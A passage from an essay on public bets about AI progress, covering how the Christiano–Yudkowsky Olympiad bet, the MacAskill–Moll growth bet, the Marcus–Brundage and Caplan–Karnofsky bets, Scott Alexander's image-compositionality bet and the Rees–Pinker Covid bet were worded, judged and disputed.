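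In a comment on deBoer's post, one reader argued that the betting norm comes from traders. A trader who makes bets all day looks suspicious when refusing one, the reader said, but most people aren't in that business. Another reader reported making a bet with the AI Futures team, the group behind *AI 2027*, against extreme growth, "back when they were accepting them". That reader wins if American economic growth averages 20% a year or less over every five-year period that ends during the bet.

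The growth bet of August 2026 shows that people with public reputations can agree quickly. Moll proposed it on 14 August, and MacAskill suggested terms the same day. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen then joined MacAskill's side, each staking $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

Losing his bet with Moll would be less embarrassing for MacAskill than losing to Marcus would have been for Musk. MacAskill and Moll are both established academics, so neither would be losing to an unknown. The odds also made the bet worth taking if MacAskill thought explosive growth was more than 20% likely, so losing wouldn't show that he was wrong to take it. At even stakes, Musk would have lost on something he had called probable.

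Being well known may even have made the growth bet easier to arrange. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes the wager as "an honor commitment backed by reputation", and no third party held the stakes. An anonymous bettor would have had no reputation to offer as security.

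## Turning a broad disagreement into terms that can be checked

Moll and MacAskill agreed on written terms in two days, which is unusual. Two people who trust each other and want to bet may still find nothing to bet on, because nobody can look up whether AI is "dangerous" or "advancing suddenly". They have to replace the disputed claim with a condition that a judge could check. They may argue about whether the condition has been met if it stays close to the claim, but one that is easy to check, like most of the milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, may not settle much of the original disagreement.

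Suppose a pessimist and an optimist bet on whether AI will throw society into upheaval by 2035. The chance of upheaval is 90% if the pessimist's general view of AI is right and 10% if the optimist's is right. A clear upheaval would multiply an onlooker's odds in favor of the pessimist's view by 90/10, or 9. But "upheaval" is vague, so suppose the judge has a 30% chance of ruling incorrectly. The chance that the judge declares an upheaval is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% if the pessimist's view is right and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34% if the optimist's is right, so that ruling multiplies the odds by only about 1.9.

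Suppose they bet instead on whether an AI wins a mathematics contest, which anyone can check. An AI victory has a 16% chance under one picture and an 8% chance under the other, so a victory would double the odds of the first picture against the second. The contest has much less to do with the dispute, but its result is about as informative as the unreliable judge's announcement.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

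In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, spent hours looking for a bet on how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually. In 2018 he had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly became powerful enough to kill everyone. Christiano wanted bets on record because Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprised people like Christiano.

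On 14 September, in a conversation they later published, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano expected it to climb quickly to under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky had no rival forecast and thought he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leaped ahead in two. He might have bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve, but Christiano wouldn't have been surprised by stagnation either, and wanted to bet only on whether income would pass some figure. They couldn't define how jumpy the income would have to be for Yudkowsky to win. Income might also fail to reflect a great improvement in the tool, because programmers might adopt it slowly and competition could keep Codex's earnings far below its value to users.

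Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large markup and that its shares would underperform those of other companies exposed to AI. He had invested on this view the year before and lost, because his other chip stocks rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Yudkowsky had no opposing view, so Christiano would have been betting against the stock market rather than against him.

They came closer to agreeing on terms for a bet about economic growth. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. He could win as soon as that happened, but Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. As Christiano told him, "you don't get to win until doom". Yudkowsky also wanted to exclude a year in which output merely recovered from a pandemic.

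They disagreed about whether output was the right thing to measure. In a discussion with Ajeya Cotra a week later, Yudkowsky said that world output had never felt very relevant to him. If computing hardware production quadrupled from 2.5% of the economy, he said, that would look more like the start of the scenario he feared, though total output might rise by only 10%.

In a further discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra suggested choosing a set of AI performance tests and betting on how many would improve faster than their past trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail once they had to name numbers, because he and Christiano each thought their own view fitted the existing trends and would extrapolate the same graphs. He also expected developers to aim at the tests, which would keep scores on trend but make them less meaningful. He thought people's overall sense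 of how intelligent an AI was would be harder to fool but also harder to measure.

Yudkowsky then named events that would count in Christiano's favor, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano's view didn't require this to happen soon, so it would never count against him that it hadn't happened. To find something that would count against him, Yudkowsky raised the possibility of a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the economy took off.

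Christiano put the chance that this would happen before sustained growth of 7% a year at one third, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. But Yudkowsky was confident mainly that the growth wouldn't come. He put the chance of a proof before the world ended at about 40% if the world ended within five years, and 65% if it ended later. He also worried that growth might reach 7% without much help from AI. Christiano then said he wouldn't find such a proof very surprising either.

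The most promising disagreement was about how much a single new idea could help. Christiano said he would be surprised if one helped more than quadrupling the computing power, while Yudkowsky expected such gains to keep happening. Christiano looked up the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and was surprised to find that the transformer had cut the computing needed by a factor of roughly 10 on one translation test and 100 on another. They discussed whether some laboratory would again beat its rivals' translation systems by a factor of ten. To settle this, they would have needed to know how much computing each system had used and whether the rivals had been trying hard. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would release such data for their expensive models.

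These failures don't show that Yudkowsky was avoiding a bet, because someone can have good reason to expect an outcome without knowing what will happen on the way. An engineer might have known that people could reach the Moon without knowing the year. But Christiano was right that a view that makes no distinctive predictions about events before the end shouldn't get credit for those events. Many small bets could have tested Yudkowsky's claim that the near future is hard to predict. Christiano imagined eight events, each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none happened, the evidence would favor Christiano by a factor of (0.96/0.88)^8, or about 2. If exactly one happened, it would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6. They eventually found one such question.

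### The Olympiad question

In November 2021, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI won gold in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance at around 1%. He later put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at under 4%, while Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%.

Christiano then read through the papers from the previous ten years. He found two on which he could imagine a very impressive theorem-proving program winning gold and four more on which it would be tough but possible. He had also underestimated how often contestants could win gold by solving only four problems. He raised his figure for gold to 8% and added a harder condition, to which he gave 4%. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), stated both:

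- An AI built before the contest can win a gold medal at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad under its time limits. Christiano's probability was 8% and Yudkowsky's was 16%.
- An AI can solve the hardest problem under the same conditions. Christiano's probability was 4%, and Yudkowsky gave none.

The "hardest problem" was the sixth, unless the sixth was about geometry, or the third was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and the sixth was about algebra. In those cases it was the third. Christiano would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a procedure in advance. The two men took the time limits from an existing challenge to AI developers. They dropped its requirement that the winning program be open source, because a company's decision to keep its program private would not show what the program could do.

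Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. If Yudkowsky won, he would get one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If Christiano won, he would get about an eighth of a bit, because the ratio of their probabilities that the event would not happen was 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, observers who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. He moved this to a footnote and softened it after a reader objected that neither man had studied the question enough to justify so large a change.

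Christiano thought a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he wrote that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether AI progress would be smooth, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to break.

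Readers found ways for a machine to win without the ability the bet was meant to test. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, explained that a program could solve many geometry problems by turning them into equations and working through the algebra. He thought a specialized program might score 35 out of 42 points on the 2015 paper without being close to solving the sixth problem. Christiano agreed that the hardest problem might also be of a type that suits machines. He put the chance that one such type would appear as the hardest problem during the four contests as high as 10%, with a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. This alone came to 5%, more than the 4% he had given to the whole condition.

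His rule for choosing the hardest problem mattered in 2024. That year the third problem was about combinatorics and the sixth about algebra, so under his rule the third counted as the hardest. Google DeepMind announced that its AI had reached silver-medal standard and had solved the sixth problem, though some answers took up to three days. The AI had failed to solve the third problem.

In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement, which said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score for answers that the Olympiad's coordinators had graded.

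These results met the conditions on the medal and the time limits. Outsiders couldn't verify when OpenAI had finished its model, but both companies announced their scores within a week of the exam. Both systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance didn't happen. A reader of his post reported confirming the gold-medal result, which gave Yudkowsky his one bit.

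Yudkowsky and Christiano avoided a dispute about the deadline because the results came early. Both had originally spoken of AI being able to win gold by the end of 2025. But on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, Christiano explained that he hoped to settle the bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, because that was much more precise. If an AI had first reached gold-medal level in November 2025, Yudkowsky would have won under his original wording and lost under the wording Christiano preferred.

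Even after a clear result, one reader said he had lost track of what underlying views had produced the disagreement.

### The growth bet, clause by clause

The August 2026 growth bet, $60,000 against $240,000, is closer to the original dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because a sudden boom is one of the things people expect from advanced AI. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if American gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output) per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest figure from any quarter at least a year earlier.

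The bettors chose an official series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, so they don't have to decide for themselves how fast the economy is growing. The series is adjusted for inflation and measured per person, so neither rising prices nor a growing population would be enough to win the bet.

Measuring growth from the previous peak, as in Barnett and Sanders's bet, solves the problem Yudkowsky raised about pandemics. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and returns to 100 a year later. It has grown 17.6% in that year but is no higher than before the slump. The rule also delays a win for MacAskill's side if a real boom follows a recession. If output per person falls 10% and AI then raises it 25% in a year, it is still only 12.5% above the peak.

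The population includes only human beings. If the government ever counted AI systems as people, a boom in output per person could disappear from the figures. With one AI system counted for every ten humans, a 20% rise in output per human would appear as a rise of about 9%.

The bureau revises its figures, so the bettors also had to agree on which figure counts. Normally MacAskill's side wins as soon as any release shows a rise of 15%. If a release shows between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the bureau's third estimate for that quarter instead. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. Luck could still decide a result just outside this range. For example, MacAskill's side would win with a first estimate of 15.6% even if the bureau later cut it to 14.9%, and would lose with a first estimate of 14.4% for the final quarter even if the bureau later raised it to 15.1%.

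If the bettors dispute the result or the bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide. The bettors haven't chosen an arbiter or said what happens if they can't agree on one. Choosing at the start would have been easier, because once a dispute begins, each side can guess which candidates would rule in its favor.

The stakes also rise with consumer prices, and the terms split the wager into three separate bets so that nobody has to cover another person's debt.

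Despite the bet's title, its terms don't require AI to cause the growth. American output rose by more than 17% in both 1941 and 1942, as factories turned to war production, so a large enough war could win the bet for MacAskill's side. A disaster could also win it, because if half the population died and output fell by 40%, output per surviving person would be 20% higher.

Much of the harm that pessimists fear would not show up in GDP. An AI company could gain control of the government, or AI could help a dictator watch everyone, while the economy grew at 3%. GDP can also miss benefits. If AI gave everyone free access to medical advice they now pay for, measured output might fall. A boom in China, or one that starts in 2034, also would not count under the bet's terms.

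Most of these omissions are tolerable in a bet about growth. MacAskill and Moll disagree about whether AI will make the American economy grow explosively, and their number measures such growth well.

### Leaving the decision to a panel or a bettor

When no official statistic measures what two people disagree about, they can let someone use judgment. Marcus and Brundage chose a panel. Brundage wins if, by the end of 2027, AI can do eight of ten tasks. Four are close to tests that Marcus had proposed to Musk: following a film, answering questions about a novel, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and putting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other six are:

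- Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Both men agree that passing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that an AI is general, so the tasks address their dispute more directly than a single test score would. They left out robotics because Brundage had paid less attention to it and they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. The terms don't allow ten separate programs to do one task each, though developers may adapt a system somewhat.

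The judges decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This prevents Brundage from losing just because no company had a commercial reason to attempt a task. But the judges may then have to decide whether a task is feasible when nobody has demonstrated it.

To win, Brundage needs an AI to pass at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, because there are only seven others. Those three are the hardest to judge. Critics argue every year about which films deserved their Oscars, and scientists often wait decades for a Nobel Prize because the importance of a discovery takes time to become clear.

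Small errors by the judges also matter when the score is close to eight. If an AI can do exactly eight tasks and the judges have an independent 10% chance of misjudging each task, the chance that they credit it with at least eight is only about 50%.

Marcus and Brundage revised the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI must now succeed on every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results that are already in formal libraries or that can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. They left the limit on extra reading to be announced. The bet is still open. The two men must agree on the judges, who may take months after the deadline to decide.

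Karnofsky and Caplan bet, without an outside judge, on whether world output will quadruple or halve by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if either result is "plausible — according to Bryan Caplan", and otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These stakes imply a probability of one sixth. World output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, whereas growth of 3% a year would raise it by about 80%. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

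Under his published terms, Caplan must consider actual world output rather than official statistics. Karnofsky was thinking of AI systems that build huge amounts of equipment in space for their own purposes. Statisticians might leave this equipment out because no person made, sold or used it, but Caplan has promised to count it. The clause about output halving also lets Karnofsky win after many kinds of disaster that would leave Moll's side ahead in the growth bet.

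Caplan has a conflict of interest, because ruling for himself instead of Karnofsky would make him $6,000 better off. The terms partly offset this by requiring him to pay if he finds it merely "plausible" that output quadrupled. His reputation for honoring bets is also worth far more to him than $6,000. He chose Alex Tabarrok, Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma, in that order, as backup judges. If he dies or becomes incapacitated, one of them still names a winner, but nobody pays.

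The three bets compare as follows:

| Bet | Who decides | What it captures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moll–MacAskill | Official GDP figures, with an arbiter for disputes | Explosive American growth | Misses harm and benefits outside GDP |
| Marcus–Brundage | A panel the bettors still have to agree on | Broad ability in one kind of AI | May depend on what deserves a Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel |
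| Caplan–Karnofsky | Caplan | Extreme change, good or bad, even if statistics miss it | The judge has money at stake |

Karnofsky's arrangement covers the most outcomes, but few pessimists could copy it because it depends on an opponent whose honesty they trust more than his opinions about AI. Two strangers would be better off betting on a statistic, even one that leaves out part of what they care about.

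### Is the negotiation worth the stake?

Writing good terms takes time, and the expected gain from a small bet is rarely worth it. Caplan and Karnofsky's terms took a month of work. Suppose Karnofsky gives his side a 30% chance of winning and Caplan gives it 3%. Karnofsky expects to gain $800 and Caplan $820. The stakes are adjusted for inflation but earn no interest. If money could otherwise grow at 5% a year, $800 in 20 years is worth about $300 today. Three hours of negotiation would cancel that gain for someone whose time is worth $100 an hour.

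Larger stakes justify more work on the terms. If MacAskill gives his side of the growth bet a 30% chance, he expects to gain $5,000 for charity, worth about $3,500 today if the bet runs until early 2034. At the same hourly value, he could spend up to 35 hours on the terms before the effort outweighed the gain. Albanie, Cohen and Ho put up much more money on the same terms, so the work of writing them was spread over three bets.

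Christiano and Yudkowsky had no money at stake. Judging by the time stamps on their published discussions, they talked live for about seven hours, mostly about AI itself rather than the wording of a bet. At $100 an hour each, their time was worth $1,400, not counting their written comments and Christiano's study of old Olympiad papers. Few people would do this much work to win a $100 bet, so they evidently valued the discussion for its own sake.

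Borrowing someone else's terms takes much less work than writing new ones. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that its author arranged with Michael Vassar on Twitter. They used the conditions of a Metaculus question, dropped its open-source requirement and named Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any disagreement. Grilo also offers to settle his bets on superintelligence by a Metaculus question. But existing questions tend to be about test scores, capabilities and growth, so a pessimist who borrows one usually ends up betting on how fast AI will advance rather than on whether it will do harm.

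## Disputes over who has won

Scott Alexander and Vitor wrote the terms of their $100 bet on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, in June 2022. People argued for the next three years about whether AI had met those terms, and much of the argument was about a bell, a robot's hat and the color of a basketball.

The bet was about compositionality, which here means combining the parts of a picture as a sentence describes. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had just introduced, was bad at this. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of further research to fix such mistakes. Vitor thought that a program would need a real internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

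Under the terms, which appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they would try five prompts on the best image generator available on 1 June 2025:

- In stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth.
- In oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
- In digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
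- As a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick.
- In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

The program would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

Allowing ten tries per prompt makes the test much easier. A program that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. Vitor realized soon after making the bet that this was too generous to Alexander, but didn't think it was a reason to pull out.

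The score depended on who graded the pictures as well as which program drew them. Surge AI, which appears in the table, is a company that hires people to evaluate AI output.

| Date | Program | Graded by | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
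| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

### An early claim of victory

Three months into the bet, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He thought Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Google had not released Imagen, so a reader who worked there got permission to run the prompts for him. Imagen also did not draw people. Alexander and Vitor agreed to use robots instead, but they disagreed about what a robot farmer should look like.

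Alexander graded the pictures himself. He accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" because asking for a robot had made the prompt harder. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, rejecting a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. Both decisions made the newer program look better. He disclosed them and published some of the pictures, so readers could see where they disagreed with him.

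Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked ten of the company's raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, and five accepted the best one of the llama. Of the five who doubted the llama picture, some thought the object near the llama's tail was a globe rather than a bell, and others weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or the robot was holding it. None of the raters thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

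The tie over the bell didn't decide the result. If one more rater had accepted the llama, Imagen would have passed two prompts, but Alexander needed three. He also needed the farmer prompt, which the switch to robots had complicated. Still, the terms had no rule for counting votes, and a tie could easily matter in a closer case. When people in general are evenly split about a picture, a panel of ten has about a 25% chance of a tie and a 38% chance of a majority each way.

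Surge also showed pictures to people who hadn't seen the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This keeps people from seeing a bell just because they are looking for one, and nobody who described the llama mentioned a bell on its tail. But guessing the prompt is a stricter test than the terms required, because people leave out details that are in plain view. The guessers described the robot and cat as being on a stage or a countertop, and nobody mentioned a factory.

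In another comparison, 20 raters judged Imagen's pictures against DALL-E 2's without knowing which program had made each one. Alexander had marked DALL-E 2's farmers as a failure and Imagen's as a success, but the raters slightly preferred DALL-E 2's. A bettor who grades pictures knowing which program made them can easily be more lenient with one program than the other.

Surge's article says Alexander stood to win $3,000. The published terms list $100, and the article doesn't explain the difference, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

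On 8 October 2022, Alexander retracted his claim on the corrections page of Astral Codex Ten and said he would keep watching for the rest of the three years. The claim was also premature under the terms, which called for a test on a single date. If a bettor can test every new program and claim victory the first time one passes, mistakes by the judge tend to help that bettor. If a judge has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a program that falls short, the chance of at least one wrong pass in five separate tests is 41%. Alexander's opponent, Vitor, could win only by waiting until June 2025.

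Marcus (2022), *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, raised a similar problem, complaining that Alexander had tried several programs and celebrated the one with the best score. The terms let Alexander choose the program, but only on the due date. Marcus also thought five prompts were far too few. He recommended Winoground, an existing test that by his count had 1,600 items, with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order. But Winoground tests whether a program can match captions to pictures, and Alexander and Vitor were betting on whether a program could draw pictures from prompts.

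The disagreement was harder to resolve because outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment. Marcus had asked Google for access to Imagen several times and got no reply. He suggested that the company had used Alexander for publicity. Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that Google had no part in his mistake and that he had gone around begging for someone to run the prompts.

### Forecasting the judge

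The argument led to a new forecasting question, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), which opened in December 2022 with the condition that a model win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Forecasters were now predicting Chen's opinion, although Gwern was still the judge of the bet itself.

Chen published his verdict on 8 January 2024 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024). Surge generated ten pictures per prompt with each program and had five raters assess them. Midjourney failed every prompt. DALL-E 3 passed two, with nine of its ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures judged acceptable. None of its llamas had a bell on the tail, and none of its ravens had a key.

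The result depended on the pictures of the astronaut and the fox. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to be floating beside the astronaut. In another, the astronaut was holding the fox, but it was hard to say what was on its mouth. Chen asked people who write detailed image descriptions to describe both pictures, without telling them the prompt. One saw a cherry in the second fox's mouth, and another thought the fox was sticking its tongue out. Chen rejected both pictures. If he had accepted either, DALL-E 3 would have passed a third prompt and Alexander would have won.

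Metaculus resolved the question as No, although the community forecast stood at 90%. Alexander reported that users of prediction markets had put the chance at 62%. Some of them were outraged and insulted Chen.

The forecasters may have been overconfident about the pictures, or they may have forgotten to allow for a strict judge. Someone who was 90% sure a program would draw good enough pictures, but thought there was a one-in-three chance that Chen would reject them, should have forecast 60%. Chen published his counts, sample pictures and reasons, so people could check his work. But a forecaster who saw lipstick where Chen did not had little basis for an appeal, because the question was whether Chen was satisfied.

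Surge had a commercial interest in looking rigorous, since it sells this kind of evaluation and advertised its services in both articles. It had less reason to favor Vitor, and Chen wrote that he was confident Alexander would win by 2025.

By late 2024, Alexander thought Google's Imagen 3 had earned three passes, while a forum user who had tried the same program counted four. Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm the result, so he decided to let the bet run until its due date. Chen's absence only caused a delay, because the terms named Gwern as a judge. If Chen had disappeared a year earlier, Metaculus couldn't have asked him whether he was satisfied, which was the subject of its question.

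On 1 June 2025, a reader helped Alexander run the five prompts on GPT-4o, and Alexander thought the pictures matched all of them on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The color didn't matter this time, because Alexander could have lost two prompts and still won. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of misjudging each prompt, independently of the others. A program that draws all five scenes correctly would win about 94% of the time, but one that draws exactly three correctly would win only about 65%. As in Marcus and Brundage's bet, a judge's errors matter most when the result is close. Alexander's first claim was that close, because he needed the cat and both of the doubtful passes, the llama and the farmer.

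Readers still argued about red basketballs. Alexander had also posted a picture of a fox with a basketball, and one reader measured its colors in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. The reader said the red value is about 1.5 times the green value on an orange fruit, but was about 2.5 times on the fox's head and about five times on the ball, and concluded that the ball was red. Another reader thought even an ordinary basketball could reasonably be called red.

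### Whether the pictures settled the argument

Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but disputed what the win proved. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he wrote that Alexander had proved the modest claim that AI could draw certain pictures, then acted as though he had proved the much larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality.

Alexander's post gave him grounds for this. In its opening sentence, Alexander says the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", a phrase that isn't in the terms. He had been more careful in 2022, when he said he didn't want to claim Imagen had fully mastered compositionality. He told Marcus then that the pictures were only "some evidence", and agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how little anyone can conclude from five examples.

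Marcus's most serious objection was that the five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their programs on them, on purpose or by accident. To show that success on these prompts didn't carry over to others, he asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

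Secret prompts would have made the bet more informative. Suppose a program with a general ability to combine parts has a 95% chance of passing, while one that has learned only common combinations has a 60% chance if it may have seen the prompts in training. A pass then multiplies the odds that a program has the general ability by about 1.6. If new prompts cut the second program's chance to 20%, a pass would multiply those odds by almost 5. Gwern could have written five new prompts on the due date, though both bettors would have had to trust him to make them about as hard as the old ones.

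Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o hadn't simply memorized the answers. Marcus found that it could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. One of Alexander's readers tried altered versions of examples that Marcus had used in 2022, including a stack of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, and ChatGPT got them right. But it made many mistakes when the reader asked for a woman writing with her left hand and a watch showing 3:20. The reader wasn't certain which image program ChatGPT was using, so these results are only a rough guide to what GPT-4o could do.

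Alexander bases his larger argument on a pattern he described in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Critics point to something an AI can't do and say it requires real understanding. A bigger model does it a year or two later, and the critics find something else. He had tested this on text by giving a newer model nine questions that Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failings. It answered five to seven correctly, depending on how strictly he graded. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples.

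He believes there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. When a program can match patterns as deep as the ones people can match, he argues, we call that understanding. But he found a counterexample himself when GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He suspected that it struggled as a person would to remember long instructions after hearing them once, but admitted that he couldn't prove this.

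The pattern is a good reason not to treat any single failure, including Marcus's stage picture, as permanent. It is weaker evidence that programs will stop failing, because a program could correct each famous mistake and still make new ones. Marcus also has an advantage, because he can see what a program does before choosing an example that defeats it. People fail drawing tests too, and several of Alexander's readers discussed how often people draw bicycles that couldn't work. They disagreed about whether this shows poor understanding or only poor technique. Giving human illustrators and an AI the same new prompts would show whether the AI's mistakes are unusual.

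One reader defended the bet by pointing out that it was between Alexander and Vitor and captured their disagreement well. Marcus had never agreed that five pictures could represent his view, and says he stayed out of the bet because he thought it was stupid. The result counts more heavily against Vitor than against Marcus, because Vitor had expected the problem to be about as hard as human-level AI. Vitor meant the bet to turn intuitions into claims that could prove wrong and to make it harder for people to change their claims afterward, not to settle the question scientifically.

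Marcus ended by asking Alexander whether he wanted another bet. Marcus had found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour, and predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. A bet on that prediction could be a better test, because nobody could train a program on the examples in advance. The bettors would need to agree on who searches, for how long, and who decides whether a picture is wrong.

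### Rees, Pinker and the origin of Covid-19

The bet between Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker depends on a disputed fact, namely what happened in China in late 2019. People cannot check this by looking, as they could with the llama.

The two men bet $400 in 2017, with the money going to charity. According to Ridley, a science writer who is friends with both, Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" (an attack or an accident) would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker replied that nothing close to this had ever happened. The worst cases he listed were a cult's poisoning of 751 people, none of whom died, anthrax letters that killed five, and a Soviet anthrax leak that killed 66.

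Rees had made a similar prediction in 2002, when he staked $1,000 that an instance of bioerror or bioterror would have "killed a million people" by 2020, according to *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* on Hennessy's View. The later wording counts casualties, ideally including people who need hospital treatment, and uses the highest number reported by any of several health agencies. More than a million people died of Covid-19 in the second half of 2020 alone, so the number was high enough. On 27 April 2020, Ostertag had already noted on his blog that Covid-19 had killed 211,533 people and asked whether it was a bioerror.

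Rees should win if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker should win if people caught it from animals with no laboratory involved. The terms name agencies to count casualties, but a casualty count doesn't show the cause. Scientists and governments still disagree about the cause, and American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions. Ridley expected Rees to pay Pinker, which he thought would be the wrong result. The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* reported that Rees was concerned that identifying a "villain" would worsen relations between the United States and China, so he had a reason to hope he wouldn't be proved right.

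The bet's period had ended by mid-2021, but UnHerd reported that the bet was not yet settled. That June, the *New Statesman* published Rees (2021), *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article on the bet introduced with the question of whether it was time to decide a winner. It isn't clear whether Long Bets has ruled since.

When the evidence is incomplete, the ruling depends on which rule the judge applies. Suppose the judge thinks a laboratory accident is 60% likely. Rees wins if the judge goes by the more likely cause, but Pinker wins if Rees has to prove his case. The judge could also divide the money in proportion to the probabilities, with $240 going to Rees's charity and $160 to Pinker's. All three rules are reasonable, so the bettors should have chosen one in 2017, when neither knew whom it would help.

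Bets on AI disasters could run into the same problem. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a virus, investigators might never learn how much the chatbot helped, or whether the outbreak was deliberate. A pessimist who had bet that AI would cause a million deaths might then be unable to prove that it had, even if a million people had died. MacAskill and Moll avoided this problem by betting on growth, whatever its cause.

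Bettors can settle a dispute about causes if they agree to accept a judge's view of the probabilities. Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, and Peter Miller each staked $100,000 on where Covid-19 came from. They debated the evidence at length before two judges. Both judges ruled in early 2024 that a natural origin was more likely, so Miller won. Rootclaim continued to argue that the virus had come from a laboratory.

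## Whether losers pay, and whether a court would make them

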